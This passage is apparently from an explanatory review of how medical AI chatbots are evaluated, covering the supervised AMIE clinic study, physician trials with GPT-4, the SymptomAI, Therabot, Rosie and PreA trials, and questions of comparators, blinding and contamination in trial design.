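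The study also used only ten scenarios, all common problems ranging from a cold to a blood clot in the lung. People may do better or worse with a rare disease they have never heard of. Recruiting more participants would not have solved this, because they would have read the same ten cases.

The models are now several generations old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether their users will too. Information is still lost in dialogue, since the newer models in Hx2Dx also did much worse when they had to question a simulated patient.

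The best evidence that this part of the problem can be reduced comes from a study of people describing their own symptoms. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five chatbots, all based on Google's Gemini but given different instructions. One let the user guide the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four had to interview the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these worked from the standard questions that doctors learn, and two chose their own.

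The interviewing chatbots were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead. An answer counted as accurate if the person's diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five suggestions. Accuracy was 77.5% when the model asked the doctors' questions and 72.1% when it chose its own, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers got the improvement over the user-led chatbot by changing only the instructions, so developers seem able to act on Lumley's complaint about missing questions.

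People may also welcome a model's questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people with real health questions compared an ordinary LLM with a version that asked for more context. They preferred the version that asked, and rated it more helpful and more efficient. But the study tested preferences, so it doesn't show that the advice was any better.

In the Fitbit study, Breda and colleagues could check the chatbot's suggestions only for the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis from a health professional, fewer than one in ten participants. More importantly, they scored the chatbot's list, not what users concluded from it. In the Oxford experiment, it was more common for users to leave out a right answer the model had suggested than for the model not to suggest it. Better interviewing would not necessarily help a user choose between five possible diagnoses.

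A much larger experiment in China could help settle this. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is a registered trial with 6,360 participants and 48 written cases. Participants list up to three possible causes and choose a level of care, then use either a DeepSeek model or a search engine and answer again. The trial has nearly five times as many cases as the Oxford study and records people's answers before they get help. The registry lists it as completed but gives no results. For now, there is good evidence that a chatbot can get more of the necessary facts from people, but little evidence that people have become better at using what it tells them.

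### Doctors with an LLM

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's suggestions help doctors reach the right diagnosis. In their randomised trial of 50 physicians, half worked through written cases with their usual reference sources, and the other half also had GPT-4. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases. Experts who did not know which group a physician was in marked both the reasoning and the diagnosis.

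Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians might have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial didn't test any of these explanations.

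A later trial of the same model had a more encouraging result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked through five cases on managing patient care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, but took about two minutes longer per case. Some of the gain may have come from the extra time. In the earlier trial, physicians with GPT-4 were, if anything, slightly faster than those without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The two trials also used different tasks and marking schemes, so comparing them does not show that LLMs are generally better at helping with treatment than with diagnosis.

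Doctors can also trust a model too much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions with help from an LLM that cited its sources. The researchers deliberately did not tell them that the model's answers or citations would sometimes be wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall, but they also relied on the model when it was wrong. The model was right on about 86% of the questions from which the researchers drew their sample. A doctor who never checked the answers of a model that accurate could still improve on average, while making new mistakes on the cases it got wrong.

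## The first supervised studies with real patients

Before a randomised trial, researchers usually introduce a medical AI in steps, each riskier for patients than the last. The system first runs silently on real cases, then talks to patients while a clinician watches, and then moves to more clinics, often with lighter supervision.

### Silent running

In silent running, also called shadow mode, a model receives data from real patients as they seek care, but neither the patients nor their clinicians see its output. In the sudden headache example, a hospital could give a model transcripts of calls to its nurse helpline and record which callers the model would have sent to hospital, while the nurses handled the calls as usual. Some weeks later, researchers would compare the model's choices with the nurses' choices and the eventual diagnoses.

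Running the model on real patients while keeping its output secret tests it on patients' own words and on a realistic mix of cases, in which most headaches are harmless. It can also create an ethical problem, because a patient could die if the model flags a brain bleed that the nurse missed and no one sees the output. Researchers therefore need to decide beforehand who will look at the output and when.

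Silent running suits a model that reads scans or records better than one that holds conversations, because a chatbot cannot question a patient without the patient noticing. A model tested on the helpline transcripts would depend on the nurse's questions, so the test would miss the weakness in interviewing that lowered the models' scores in CRAFT-MD and Hx2Dx.

Researchers can still test part of a chatbot's work silently. In the AMIE clinic study, the system wrote a management plan for each patient, covering tests, treatment and follow-up. The researchers stored these plans for later marking and did not show them to the patient or the doctor.

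### Supervision and stopping rules

In the next step, the system talks to patients and a clinician can intervene. The researchers set stopping rules (conditions for ending a conversation or halting the whole study) in advance, because people who have spent years on a system may be tempted to explain away the first bad event.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes several supervision arrangements, some stricter than others. A physician has to rate each reply from Mo, a chatbot run by Alan Health, within 15 minutes, which is a long wait in an emergency such as a brain bleed. Hippocratic AI limits its agents to low-risk tasks that involve no diagnosis, and has them hand over to nurses.

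If a closely supervised study goes well, researchers can extend it to other clinics and to patients they first excluded, or have a doctor review the conversations afterwards instead of live. They can then see whether the first result depended on one unusually well-staffed clinic, and estimate how many patients would agree to join a randomised trial and how many would drop out.

### What DECIDE-AI asks researchers to report

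Vasey and colleagues published DECIDE-AI in 2022 as a reporting guideline for early clinical studies of AI systems that support medical decisions. It covers the stage between laboratory tests and large trials. It lists 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones that researchers should report so that others can judge whether a larger trial is justified. It does not set a pass mark or prescribe a study design.

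Under DECIDE-AI, researchers should state which version of the system they used, what information went into it and how its output reached the person making the decision. They should define significant errors, explain how they looked for them and report those they found, along with any changes to the system during the study. They should also report how often users agreed with the system and whether users needed time to learn to work with it. These human factors count as part of the result under the guideline, because a system that works well for experts may fail when a hurried clinician uses it.

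Brodeur and colleagues' preprint followed a different checklist, TRIPOD-LLM, which covers studies of LLMs more generally. The preprint still reports much of what DECIDE-AI requires, including that the researchers changed the model after 50 conversations because the system had become slow.

### How the AMIE study worked

Brodeur and colleagues ran the AMIE study from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice with about 40,000 patients. The practice belongs to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. The preprint appeared in March 2026, and *The Lancet* published the study that October.

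Patients used a different version of AMIE from the one in the first actor study. Google built this version on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, with no extra medical training, and gave it instructions for steering the conversation. AMIE asked about the main complaint, then chose further questions to fill gaps in the history and distinguish between possible diagnoses. It summarised the history so that the patient could correct it. At the end, it listed possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the doctor.

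The study was open to adults who already attended the practice and had booked an urgent appointment about a single problem. Triage staff had decided that they did not need emergency care. English had to be their primary language, and they needed a laptop or desktop computer so that the supervising physician could watch the chat through a shared screen. The researchers excluded patients known to be pregnant and those with mental health complaints, for which AMIE had not been validated.

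During the study, 1,452 urgent visits were scheduled, and 140 eligible patients agreed by telephone to take part. Of these, 114 started the session with AMIE and 100 completed it. System failures prevented five from finishing, and seven others had technical trouble or departed from the protocol. The last two turned out to meet the exclusion criteria, one for pregnancy and the other for mental health, because what they wanted to discuss did not match the reason for the visit in their charts. Evidently, some patients will bring complaints that a chatbot isn't intended for, even when staff screen them first.

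Seven physicians shared the supervision, and one of them watched each conversation from start to finish with their own camera and microphone off. They had instructions to interrupt if any of four stop criteria applied:

- There was an immediate concern that the patient would harm themselves or someone else.
- The patient showed significant emotional distress related to the AI.
- The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation.
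- The patient asked to end the session.

After the chat, the supervisor spoke to the patient, answered concerns and corrected any errors by AMIE. The researchers paused recruitment after the first ten patients for a planned safety review. Hospital staff read all the transcripts and checked that the supervision was working, and recruitment then resumed under the same protocol.

Patients saw a different doctor or a nurse practitioner up to five days later. This clinician received the transcript and a summary, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. Two patients did not attend, one because her symptoms had gone and the other because she was outside Massachusetts and state law prohibited her video appointment. The analysis covered the remaining 98 patients. Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's chart and settled on a final diagnosis.

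### No safety stops, but some corrections

The supervisors did not stop any of the 100 conversations, but according to the preprint, they made remarks to three patients. One supervisor ruled out an emergency by asking about symptoms. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

The *Lancet* version counts more corrections than the preprint. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, it reports one hallucination (a statement the model made up) and five conversations to which supervisors added clinical information. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the total at up to six conversations. The researchers had finished recruiting long before, so the difference between the versions probably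 comes from what they counted as a correction. The preprint defines a safety stop precisely but has no comparable definition for these smaller interventions.

The corrections make the absence of stops harder to interpret. A supervisor worried about a possible emergency could resolve the concern with a few questions, without triggering a stop. That is good care, but it means the patients received AMIE's advice plus a doctor's check on it. The study does not show what the patient who might have had an emergency would have done after talking to AMIE alone. Also, 100 conversations without a stop cannot rule out a serious harm that affects one patient in a hundred.

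A doctor later rated one conversation "somewhat harmful". Hits Radio reported that AMIE had made the patient anxious by including cancer among the possible diagnoses. Live supervision is poorly suited to catching this kind of harm, because patients may start to worry only after the call, while they wait several days for their appointment. A doctor might have mentioned cancer too, but would have been there to explain how likely it was.

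The patients also knew that a physician was watching, whereas a user at home can argue with a chatbot unobserved until it agrees. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that being watched may have changed how the patients behaved, for example by discouraging them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online.

### How good were the diagnoses?

AMIE's list included the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 of the 98 patients, or 90% (95% confidence interval about 84% to 96%). The match was among the first three suggestions for 75% of patients and came first for 56% (about 46% to 66%). The 90% figure includes matches anywhere in a list of up to seven suggestions. A list that long can remind a doctor of something they overlooked, but it would be much less useful to someone at home, given how poorly the Oxford participants chose from an average of about two suggestions.

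The final diagnoses were not fully independent of AMIE. The three internists who read the charts had not seen its list, but the clinicians who wrote in those charts had received it. If a clinician found AMIE's first suggestion plausible and wrote it in the chart, the internists could have adopted it as the final diagnosis, and AMIE would have been scored as correct. This could happen most easily when nobody ordered a test that might have disproved the suggestion.

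For 52 of the 98 patients, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for these patients than for the 46 with a confirming test. This may be because AMIE's list influenced some clinicians, or because minor illnesses that need no test are easier to diagnose. The difference was not statistically significant, and Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam note that accuracy remained high where a test had confirmed the diagnosis. The list's influence on clinicians is therefore unlikely to explain most of AMIE's accuracy, though it could have added a few percentage points.

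AMIE's confidence did not indicate whether its diagnosis was right, so it would have been little help to a doctor deciding which cases to double-check. The researchers recorded the probabilities AMIE assigned to its diagnoses after each turn of the conversation. These rose as the conversation went on, whether or not its first choice turned out to be correct. In the conversations that ended with a wrong first choice, further questions did not make the diagnoses more accurate.

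### Comparing AMIE's plans with the doctors'

Physicians also compared AMIE's diagnoses and management plans with those of the clinicians who saw the patients. Three evaluators rated each case without being told which diagnoses and plans were AMIE's. An LLM had rewritten all the plans in the same format, and the researchers had cut each case's two lists of diagnoses to equal length, which usually meant shortening AMIE's. The table shows how many of the 98 cases received the highest of five ratings.

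| Highest rating for | AMIE | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| List of diagnoses | 59 | 66 |
| Appropriateness of the plan | 64 | 74 |
| Safety of the plan | 86 | 87 |
| Cost-effectiveness of the plan | 66 | 86 |
| Practicality of the plan | 73 | 91 |

The clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. The other differences could be due to chance, and Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the overall quality was similar. This is reasonable for safety, where the ratings were almost identical. It is weaker for appropriateness, because evaluators rated four of AMIE's plans unfavourably and none of the clinicians', and a study of 98 patients can easily miss a real difference of that size.

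The comparison favoured the clinicians in some ways, because they could examine the patient, read the medical record and see AMIE's interview, while AMIE had only the chat. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam suggest that the clinicians did better on cost and practicality because of this extra information and their experience of the clinic. For example, a doctor who can look into a sore ear may not need to order a test. The result therefore compares AMIE alone with clinicians who, in many cases, had its help.

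Even so, it is a useful correction to the studies with patient actors, in which AMIE did better than doctors who had to consult by text chat. AMIE's advantage disappeared once clinicians worked in their normal way. The consultation format alone may not explain the change, because the patients, clinicians and version of AMIE also differed.

The evaluators were also not completely blinded. They guessed which version came from AMIE in 84% of cases and guessed correctly in 59% of all cases. About 70% of their guesses were right, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An evaluator with a strong view of AI would often have known which answer to favour, although Brodeur and colleagues describe the blinding as robust.

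### What patients thought

Patients filled in the General Attitudes towards AI Scale three times, rating how far they agreed with sentences such as "I think artificial intelligence is dangerous". After the chat, they saw AI as more useful and were less concerned about it, and both changes lasted.

The second questionnaire came after the supervisor had talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes, so the doctor's reassurance may explain some of the improvement. The scale also measures opinions about AI in general, and patients were more reserved about AMIE itself. Fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential, and fewer than half judged it honest and trustworthy. Most of the others did not actively distrust it, since many patients chose the neutral answer and unfavourable ratings stayed below 10% on every question in that questionnaire.

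Most patients would nevertheless have been happy to use AMIE again, which suggests that people can find a system useful without being sure that it deserves their trust. In interviews with 20 of the patients, many said they had started out sceptical but came to find AMIE thorough and easy to understand. They still worried about privacy and about how it would handle complex or dangerous conditions.

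The real patients gave AMIE lower ratings than the actors in earlier studies had, and the gap was most consistent on trust. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the limits of simulation. Actors describe invented symptoms, so they have little at stake when asked about confidentiality. Physicians who read the transcripts also rated AMIE's empathy and its handling of patients' concerns higher than the patients did, so expert ratings are a poor substitute for patients' own.

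These physicians gave AMIE the top rating for gathering information in 84 of 98 conversations, and its few poor marks were mostly for not asking enough about family history. This is encouraging, since gathering information was the weakest area for most models on HealthBench Professional. But someone reading a transcript would have struggled to notice a symptom that the patient never mentioned.

### What clinicians thought

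The clinicians who saw the patients returned questionnaires for only 60 of the 98 visits. For 16 of those, they said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary. The results on usefulness and trust therefore come from the other 44, fewer than half of all visits.

In 64% of these 44 cases, the clinician trusted the information from the conversation. In 32% they were neutral, and in one case they said they did not trust it. Clinicians found AMIE helpful for preparing in 75% of cases, and in 57% they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did during the appointment. The questionnaire did not establish whether those changes were good for the patient.

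Clinicians who found the transcript useful may have been more likely to return the questionnaire, which would make these percentages too high for the clinic as a whole. The 64% corresponds to 28 visits, or 29% of all those analysed. The true share of clinicians who would have trusted AMIE after reading its transcript could be anywhere from 29% to 64%, or higher, because we don't know what those who didn't return the questionnaire thought.

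Some transcripts went unread because of how the study was set up. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so staff had to store each transcript securely and email it to the clinician. Some clinicians also disliked receiving transcripts outside their preparation time, because they then had to review the same patient twice. Connecting AMIE to the record system could fix both problems.

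The researchers interviewed the ten clinicians who had seen the most patients in the study. The clinicians compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student and said they could spend more of the appointment checking and discussing information instead of collecting it. Some supervisors worried that a doctor who read AMIE's list first might fix on one of its suggestions and stop looking for others.

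### What the study cannot establish

The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how effective AMIE is compared with the clinic's usual practice, as Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam acknowledge. A paper questionnaire or a call from a nurse might have prepared patients and doctors just as well. The title of Google's October announcement, Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026), is more optimistic. Clinicians did say in interviews that they built rapport more quickly, but the study could not check this against visits with similar patients who had not used AMIE.

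The patients were also a selected group. More than half of the clinic's urgent visits were by people over 60, while about half of the participants were under 50. Supervisors reported that older patients often needed longer, because they typed slowly or had more illnesses and medicines to describe. Screen-sharing made the study safer, but it excluded people who only had a phone, so the participants were less like the people who might use such a chatbot at home.

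Staff did not send any of the patients to emergency care, so no one has yet studied whether AMIE can handle a real emergency safely, as Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge.

In *The Lancet*, the researchers conclude that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management", according to Hits Radio. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the UK's Royal College of GPs, agrees in the same report that the study does not show how safe AMIE would be without close supervision. She wants larger, independent studies that compare such tools with current care and measure whether patients do better. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study, and many of its authors work for Google.

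## Who is randomised and what the AI is compared with

A trial of Therabot, a mental health chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, shows why the lack of a comparison group in the AMIE clinic study matters. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 210 participants to either get access to Therabot or join a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.13 points among people with access and 2.63 points among those on the waiting list, according to *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026). People often join a study when they feel at their worst, and many then improve without treatment.

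The best estimate of what Therabot added is therefore the difference, 3.5 points. The subtraction is fair because access was assigned at random. A trial can add this comparison while keeping the supervision and stopping rules of a feasibility study, but the meaning of the result depends on how the researchers set up the comparison.

### Patients, doctors or whole clinics

The simplest design randomises individual patients. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this design in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* to test PreA, a chatbot that interviews hospital patients shortly before they see a specialist and writes a report for the specialist. A computer randomly assigned each patient to use PreA alone, to use it with help from a medical assistant, or not to use it.

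This design has a weakness when the same doctor treats patients from every group. The 111 specialists in the trial read a PreA report for some patients and saw others without one. A specialist might learn a useful question from the reports and start asking it to every patient, which would make the groups more alike.

Researchers can avoid this by assigning doctors instead, as a trial in Kenya did, so that each doctor has the AI for all of their patients or for none. This is also the fairest way to measure how an AI affects a doctor's whole working day. Tao and colleagues tested whether PreA let specialists see more patients, but every specialist in their trial had it for some patients. The researchers therefore had to compare these specialists with colleagues outside the trial, matched on specialty, shift, age group, sex and job title. Specialists in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift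 and their colleagues saw 24.8. PreA may not explain the difference, because doctors who agree to try a chatbot may work faster anyway.

The time saved also looks small for such a gain. Each specialist saw an average of about 12 patients who had used PreA, and their shorter consultations saved roughly 16 minutes in total. That is enough time for the extra four patients only if all 12 came during a single shift.

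Assigning whole clinics makes sense when an AI changes how everyone there works, for example if receptionists use its reports to decide who sees which doctor. But such a trial needs more patients than one that assigns individuals, and if it includes only a few clinics, one unusually good clinic can skew the result.

### When the control group has a chatbot too

Contamination occurs when the control group gets the tested treatment or something very similar. It is harder to prevent in chatbot trials than in drug trials, because anyone with a phone can use ChatGPT. Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, cite a UK study in which 37% of adults had used such tools for emotional or mental health support.

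Suppose that 70% of people with a brain bleed go to hospital the same day without a chatbot, and 90% do so with one. A trial should find a difference of 20 percentage points. If a third of the control group uses an equally good chatbot, about 77% of that group will go to hospital the same day, and the difference shrinks to about 13 points. The trial now measures what the tested chatbot adds for people who can already use others. A health service deciding whether to buy it may care more about this smaller difference.

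Researchers can ask the control group not to use chatbots. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week trial with 147 adults. One group used ChatMind, a therapy app built on generative AI, another talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and a third only filled in questionnaires. The researchers told the third group not to use any chatbot for psychological help. People might accept such a rule for three weeks, but probably not for a year, and it would be unethical to forbid someone with a sudden severe headache to look for advice. Randomising whole clinics would not keep the control group from using chatbots either, since patients at every clinic have phones. At a minimum, researchers should ask the control group afterwards which chatbots they used.

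Trials usually use an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including control participants who used a chatbot. Excluding those participants would undo the randomisation, because people who go looking for help may be sicker than those who don't.

The same rule protects a trial against bias from dropouts. In Kuta and colleagues' trial, 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. An analysis of only those who finished would have compared the most persistent minority of the ChatMind group with most of the ChatGPT group. The researchers therefore made intention-to-treat their main analysis.

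### Who knows which group a patient is in

In a drug trial, a placebo can keep patients from knowing which treatment they are getting. People who chat with an AI usually know it is an AI, and their hopes for it can affect how they feel and how they answer questions.

Researchers can still blind the people who assess the results. In the headache trial, doctors could decide from hospital records who had a brain bleed without knowing who had used the chatbot. Blinding is harder in mental health trials, because patients often rate their own symptoms. On the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, people rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 27. Someone who has spent weeks with a chatbot and wants it to have worked may rate their symptoms as slightly less frequent than they were.

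In the PreA trial, patients knew whether they had used the chatbot. Specialists did not know which patients had received help from an assistant, but they could easily tell a PreA report from the control group's, which contained only the patient's age and sex. Basu (2026) objects in a published commentary, *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, that two of the trial's three main results therefore depend on ratings by people who knew whether the patient had used PreA.

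The third result, consultation length, came from electronic records, and Basu considers it the most reliable. Records prevent errors of memory or judgement about how long a consultation took, but a specialist who has read a PreA report may still hurry because the important questions seem to have been answered already.

### Choosing the main outcome in advance

Researchers normally register a trial's primary outcome, the main measure they will use to judge whether the treatment worked, in a public registry before the trial begins. In Kuta and colleagues' trial, ChatMind users improved significantly more than the questionnaire-only group on one depression scale, the PHQ-9, but not on another, the ODSIS. Registration matters because someone who picked a scale after seeing these data could have reported either a success or a failure. Kuta and colleagues had registered their plan and reported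 both results.

Readers can also use a registry to check whether a trial's outcomes changed. Rosie is a chatbot that answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers. The registry entry for its trial, as copied on the trial-tracking website Syfrah (2023), lists three primary outcomes: depression, emergency room visits and babies' routine check-ups. In Gallagher's account of the published trial, the primary outcomes are depression and anxiety, and emergency visits are secondary. There may be a good reason for the change, and it did not make the trial look successful, because depression, anxiety and emergency visits did not improve. If the trial had reported a benefit, the change would need an explanation.

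Among participants in the Rosie trial who were pregnant when they joined, the chatbot group reported 40% more pregnancy complications at 12 months (95% confidence interval 2% to 92%). Such a result could be due to chance: if a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes and the treatment affects none of them, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one difference will be significant at the 5% level. The researchers suggested chance and greater awareness of symptoms as possible explanations, and treated the finding as a question for future research.

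### What each comparator isolates

Trials of health chatbots use four main kinds of comparator.

| Comparator | What the control group receives | What can cause a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | The same system, but later | Anything about using the system, including attention and hope |
| Usual care | Whatever the health service normally provides | Everything the system adds to that care or replaces in it |
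| Active | Another treatment or activity | Any way in which the system works better or worse than the alternative |
| Sham | A lookalike without the part that is supposed to work | The missing part |

Comparing the AI with a waiting list accounts for people who recover without treatment, and it is easy to justify because everyone eventually gets the system. But it does not account for the encouragement people get from starting something new. People who know help is coming may also put off looking for it elsewhere, which makes the system look better than it is.

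Comparing an AI with usual care shows whether it improves on one health service's current practice, but the result may not hold in another. A hospital that already receives detailed referral letters would probably gain less from PreA than one whose specialists know only a patient's age and sex.

In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) could not form a usual-care group because the parts of China where they worked had too few primary care doctors, and doctors were also reluctant to have their consultations recorded. All 2,113 participants in the analysis therefore used the chatbot, and the trial randomised whether they first received short lessons on how to talk to it. Those who took the lessons scored higher on awareness of their health needs in the conversations (2.95 against 2.34). The trial is good evidence for the lessons, but it cannot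 show whether using the chatbot is better than not using it.

An active comparator is often a harder test than a waiting list. On the PHQ-9, the ChatMind group did better than the questionnaire-only group by 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The questionnaire-only group was in effect on a waiting list, because its members could use ChatMind afterwards. The ChatGPT group did almost as well, with an effect of 0.44, and the trial found no significant difference between the two chatbots. ChatMind's makers could cite the trial to argue that their app works, but it gives customers little reason to choose the app over ChatGPT. However, groups of 44 and 60 people are too small to establish that the two are equally good.

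Another active comparator is treatment by a person. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that distressed university students who used a conversational AI platform had lower anxiety after 12 weeks than those in face-to-face group therapy. This is a stronger result than doing better than a waiting list. It does not show that the AI gave better replies than a therapist would, because students may also have benefited from being able to use it alone and at any hour. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that the researchers think the platform is probably best as an addition to other care or as an early form of help.

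A search engine is a realistic active comparator for diagnosis. Huazhong University's large trial uses one, but its participants judge written cases, so the trial will not show what people do about their own symptoms.

A sham comparator can isolate the effect of one part of a system. *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes* (So, 2026) describes a Japanese trial of an online therapy course for depression with 1,187 adults. In one version, software analysed what users wrote and replied with sympathy or advice. Another version had the same lessons and exercises, but the on-screen character gave only neutral responses such as "Uh-huh". The researchers told both groups only that the course used "the latest technology", so they did not know which version they had. A third group was on a waiting list.

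The AI replies raised the odds that people kept taking part in a given week by 23% (95% confidence interval 9% to 39%). But in the intention-to-treat analysis, average depression scores did not differ significantly between the three groups, either at seven weeks or at the three-month follow-up. The software was much simpler than an LLM, so the trial provides little evidence about how today's chatbots would do, but its design would suit a trial of them.

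A good sham LLM chatbot would be difficult to build. Druart and colleagues argue that a control may need to match the tested chatbot's appearance and level of interaction, because a dull control makes the real system look better. But a control that is too good may also help people and hide a real effect. For example, a sham chatbot that gives patient, kind replies might already provide much of what makes the real one useful.

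### Therabot and Rosie

Therabot reduced depression compared with its control group and Rosie did not, but the two trials differed in almost every important respect.

| | Therabot | Rosie |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder | 400 people who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old |
| Depression at the start | Significant symptoms in the depression group | Half scored 3 or less out of 27 |
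| Purpose of the chatbot | Therapy | Health information |
| Comparator | Waiting list | Children's book club |
| Time of the main result | 4 weeks | 12 months |
| Extra fall in depression score with the chatbot | 3.5 points | 0.23 points (95% confidence interval from 1.05 points in the chatbot's favour to 0.59 against it) |

Participants in the Rosie trial started with symptoms too mild for Rosie to match Therabot's result. A person with a PHQ-9 score of 3 cannot improve by 3.5 points. Even a very good therapy chatbot could have lowered the average score only a little, although it might have stopped some people from becoming depressed later.

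The chatbots also served different purposes. Heinz and colleagues recruited people through advertisements on Meta's platforms and prompted those with access to use Therabot every day. The researchers had trained it on conversations they wrote to reflect good practice in psychotherapy. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), if someone says they feel nervous and overwhelmed, Therabot might suggest taking a step back and ask why they feel that way. If it detects suicidal thoughts, it shows a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line.

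Rosie is a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy, parenting and child development from a knowledge base. *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers* (Nguyen, Aparicio and colleagues, 2024) describes a small pilot study in which a clinical social worker contacted participants within 24 hours if the chatbot detected a possible emergency. A parent may find Rosie's answer about when a baby should start to crawl useful without becoming less depressed.

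The Rosie researchers paid participants 50 cents per question, up to $45, and nearly everyone in the chatbot group asked at least one. People who used the chatbot more had anxiety scores 1.63 points higher than those who used it less. Anxious parents probably ask more questions, so this difference does not show that Rosie made them anxious. The amount each person used the chatbot was not randomised, so this comparison, unlike the main one, is not protected against existing differences between the groups.

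The timing of the measurements could also explain some of the contrast. Therabot's advantage was 3.7 points at eight weeks, when follow-up ended, so nobody knows whether it would have lasted a year. A chatbot could help a new parent through a bad month without affecting their questionnaire score many months later.

The people on Therabot's waiting list received no treatment from the researchers, while Rosie's control group got a children's book every month and could contact the study staff. The Rosie researchers acknowledge that this may have narrowed the difference between the groups. The registry labels Rosie's control group "no intervention", while Gallagher calls it an active control. Because such labels can conflict, readers need to check what a control group received.

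We cannot tell from the two trials which of these differences mattered most. To find out, researchers would have to change one at a time, for example by giving Therabot to people with depression and comparing it with both a waiting list and an active treatment. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, a 2026 review, also recommends larger trials, ideally with active comparators.

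Rosie's result still makes an average benefit of more than about one point on the PHQ-9 unlikely for people like its participants. The effect on the few with serious symptoms is much less certain. Moderate to severe depression was 1.28 times as common in the chatbot group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.70 to 2.36, so the chatbot could usefully reduce the rate or more than double it.

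### PreA's effect on patients and specialists

PreA is closer to AMIE than either mental health chatbot is. It asks about symptoms and medical history, suggests up to three diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, and recommends tests. Tao and colleagues tested it at two hospitals in western China, where many patients go to a specialist without seeing a primary care doctor first. They assigned 2,138 patients or accompanying relatives to the three groups and analysed 2,069, about 690 per group.

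Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes in the control group, a 29% reduction (95% confidence interval 23% to 35%). On a scale from 1 to 5, specialists rated the PreA reports 3.69 for helping them provide care, against 1.73 for the control reports. Patients who had used PreA rated communication with the specialist as easier, at 3.99 against 3.44.

Tao and colleagues describe the specialists' higher rating as a 113% increase. Basu calls this misleading, because a percentage makes little sense on a scale that starts at an arbitrary number, and prefers to say the rating rose by about two points. Basu also argues that specialists would almost always prefer a full report to one giving only age and sex. The higher rating is therefore evidence that patient information is useful, but not that an AI has to collect it.

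Reading time also reduces the specialists' saving from 76 seconds to about 65, because they spent about 15 seconds on a PreA report and 4 seconds on a control report. Patients spent 3.5 minutes talking to PreA, so their conversations with the chatbot and the specialist together took over two minutes longer than the control group's consultations. Basu describes this as partly a transfer of work from doctors to patients. Patients may not mind much if they would otherwise have spent the time in a waiting room, and they were more satisfied overall than the control group.

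PreA may have shortened consultations because patients described their symptoms more clearly after practising on a chatbot, or because specialists who had read the report needed to ask fewer questions. The trial cannot separate these effects, because everyone who used PreA also had a report. Adding another group of PreA users whose specialists did not see the report would have shown how much the practice alone helped. A hospital would want to know this before paying to connect a chatbot to its records.

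Patients who used PreA alone did about as well as those who had an assistant. The average length of their consultations differed by 2 seconds, and the groups were large enough to make a true difference of more than about 20 seconds unlikely. Tao and colleagues conclude that PreA can operate autonomously. The evidence supports this in the narrow sense that patients can use the app without help. But a specialist saw every patient afterwards, so the trial did not test what happens when patients rely on PreA's diagnosis alone.

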